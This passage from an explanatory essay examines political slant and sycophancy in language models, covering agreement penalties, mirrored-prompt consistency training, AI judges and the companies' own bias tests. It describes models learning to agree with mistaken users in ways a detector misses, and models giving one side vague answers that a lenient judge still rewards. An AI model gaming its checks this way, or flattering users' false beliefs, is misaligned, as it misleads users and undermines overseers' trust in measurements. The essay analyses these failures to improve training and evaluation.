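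Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all false-stance prompts. This penalty keeps agreement from rising on average, though agreement could still rise on particular subjects.

The method depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which could be an AI judge, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Agreement can be hard to detect because a user may only hint at a stance, and an answer can support it through selective emphasis without saying "you're right". Training against an imperfect detector also rewards the language model for agreeing with users in ways the detector misses.

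The damage could be large. If the detector in the example catches 60% of agreeing answers, then at $k=4$ with a penalty of 0.5, the finished model agrees with mistaken users 60% of the time. The detector measures a rate of only 10%, because optimization has shifted the model towards the kinds of agreement it misses.

Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and found that this reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. The result is encouraging, but it does not show what happens when the model can learn, over many training steps, to write sycophantic answers that the agreement signal misses.

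The penalty targets sycophancy and does not correct slant. It could even add slant if most of the false beliefs on the developer's list were held by one side. It also does not directly apply to questions such as whether abortion should be legal, where a user's stance is not false. A developer could extend it to any endorsement of a political stance, but the detector would then have to distinguish a neutral answer from mild support, which Shapira and colleagues consider difficult.

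This extended penalty is simple in principle to combine with bridging, because the common score $c_\theta$ can replace $r_\theta$. In the earlier pool, which was 70% left-wing and in which every rater leaned towards the asker, the ordinary reward gave the agreeing answer leads of 0.83 and −0.14 on the two sides' prompts. Subtracting the average of those leads would leave about +0.5 and −0.5, so the slant would remain. The common score removes the slant in this example, because it gives the agreeing answer the same lead of 0.50 on both sides' prompts, and a penalty of 0.50 would then remove the sycophancy.

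### Training on mirrored political prompts

Comparing a model's responses to different prompts is another source of outside information. If the model readily criticizes one side's cause but hedges when asked to criticize the other's, the difference shows a slant, and no one has to decide which cause is right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a benchmark and a training method based on this idea.

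The benchmark has 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. Each model receives the same request, either to praise or to criticize, about both subjects in a pair. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam, offering narrower criticisms instead.

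An AI judge produces two scores. Sentiment consistency measures how similarly the model frames its responses to a pair of requests, using a list of 38 rhetorical techniques such as cherry-picking and omitting context. Helpfulness consistency measures whether the model gives substantive help with each request. Both scores are needed because a model could frame both responses evenly by hedging everything, or help fully with both requests by adopting whatever slant each prompt suggests.

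The training uses a separate set of prompts for each aim. For an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{help}}(h) & \text{on helpfulness prompts,} \\ r_{\text{bias}}(b) \times r_{\text{aux}}(h_{\text{aux}}) & \text{on sentiment prompts.} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 5. To find $b$, the judge compares the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example that an AI model wrote in advance, and places it on a scale from 1 to 5. The reward is highest at 3, midway between the examples. The last term, $h_{\text{aux}}$, is a second helpfulness score from 0 to 2. Because the terms are multiplied, a perfectly balanced but useless answer gets no reward, whereas adding them would still reward it for balance.

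Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 500 prompts of each kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge during training, and GPT-5.5 judged the results. The last column of the table shows scores on a separate test that Anthropic designed to check whether a model treats requests from opposing sides comparably.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
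|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained model did better than every larger model in the comparison, and the improvement carried over to a test with different prompts. Instructions alone were less effective. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's instruction to be even-handed, sentiment consistency rose but helpfulness consistency fell by about the same amount.

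These are good results against slant, but they depend on the AI-written examples to define balance. If the left-leaning example is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint will lean right. Phan and colleagues checked examples from several models before choosing Gemini's, but did not compare them with human-written examples. A midpoint can also be wrong on a factual question, where one side may be mistaken. They tested single exchanges, mainly about American and other Western politics.

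The experiment did not test for sycophancy. Comparing mirrored subjects could miss it if the model flattered both sides equally. Phan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to sycophancy by using one example that flatters the user and another that contradicts the user, with the highest reward for responses between the two. The midpoint could again be a poor target, because a user who is plainly wrong needs a full correction.

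Bridging could add the human standard of balance that this method lacks. Liberal and conservative raters could each choose the example that best represents their side, and a developer could replace the midpoint with an answer that both camps had approved. Training could then apply that standard to many more prompts than people could rate.

### Written principles and AI judges

A developer can also replace raters' choices with written principles and have an AI model judge which answers follow them. Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for such methods, because an AI judge that follows explicit rules does not necessarily inherit annotators' biases.

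Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives examples of political principles that the company has used in training since early 2024. Anthropic writes them as character traits in Claude's voice, then rewards answers that fit them more closely. One trait is to discuss politics so that no one could identify Claude as liberal or conservative. Another is to explain different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

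Written principles are easier to criticize than thousands of choices by anonymous raters because anyone can read them and object. The same rule also applies to both camps' prompts. But principles can still contain a bias that both camps share. One of Anthropic's traits for Claude includes the statement "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". A judge that applied this strictly might mark down an answer for correcting a user's false belief, even though Anthropic separately asks Claude to be accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar risk in grading rules that rewarded supportiveness.

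AI judges apply principles more consistently than people do. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of verdicts about even-handedness and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. That consistency may just mean that the AI judges share one view of fairness, which either camp might dispute.

Asking the same AI judge repeatedly does not correct the shared bias. If the errors in its verdicts have a correlation of 0.9, then by the formula for correlated raters, ten verdicts count as about 1.1 independent ones. Judges from several companies would help only to the extent that their errors differ.

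An AI judge's verdicts depend partly on who wrote the principles it applies, usually employees of the company that trains the model. They also depend on how the judge learned to interpret words like "fair", possibly from human ratings or other AI models' answers. The Claude 2 reward model, which was trained partly on AI judgements, still scored persuasive falsehoods higher than bare corrections. Replacing human raters with an AI judge can therefore indirectly reproduce the raters' preferences.

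Two capable judges can also interpret the same instructions differently. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude's verdicts with GPT-5's on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer only said the issue was complex instead of doing what the user asked, or when one side's case was noticeably more persuasive. Claude judged these pairs uneven. A chatbot trained using GPT-5's interpretation could learn to give one side vague answers without losing reward.

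AI judges could reduce both faults if their principles are sound and they apply them without adding a bias of their own. They remove one source of sycophancy, because the judge is not the person who wrote the prompt. Bridging could help check the rest. A developer could have balanced human panels rate a sample of answers, then look for kinds of answer that the judge scores much higher or lower than the panels' common score. This would expose a partisan bias in the judge, but not a taste that the judge and both camps share. Liberal and conservative raters could also vote on the principles themselves, which is a smaller task than rating thousands of answers.

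### What the companies' own tests measure

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The grading rules cover five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

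The older models' worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI separately reports that its then-latest GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions but moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. This fits a model with both faults, which follows either side's lead but follows liberals further, although the liberal questions may just have had stronger wording.

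OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any sign of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. For example, if 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased under this estimate.

Anthropic tests even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing perspectives on 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3% of pairs without special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of requests, down from 5.1%.

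In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 scored 99% for even-handedness, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run news site. The site tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 of its own pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm the 99%, because a model that was even-handed only 90% of the time would still pass at least 34 in about 29% of such tests.

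High scores on Anthropic's test are good evidence against one kind of slant, but a model that flattered every user equally could also score 100%. Anthropic also measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which would catch some of this flattery. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of answers, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% but acknowledged them in only 35%. Many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a joke, where leaving out the other side can be reasonable, so these low figures do not show that the models were sycophantic.

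OpenAI's test comes closer to measuring sycophancy, because it varies the slant of the question and penalizes answers that amplify that slant. But its overall score combines amplification with other faults, so a reader would need the separate amplification scores for liberal and conservative questions.

Even for slant, results depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test but 38% for sentiment consistency when Phan and colleagues looked for subtler differences in framing. The two scales are not equivalent, and Anthropic warns that other measures of bias might give different results.

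Both companies focused on American politics and used their own models as the main graders. Anthropic's paired test covers single exchanges, so it cannot show whether a model gradually adopts a user's politics over a long conversation. OpenAI left out answers that rely on web search, where a model could favour one side through its choice of sources.
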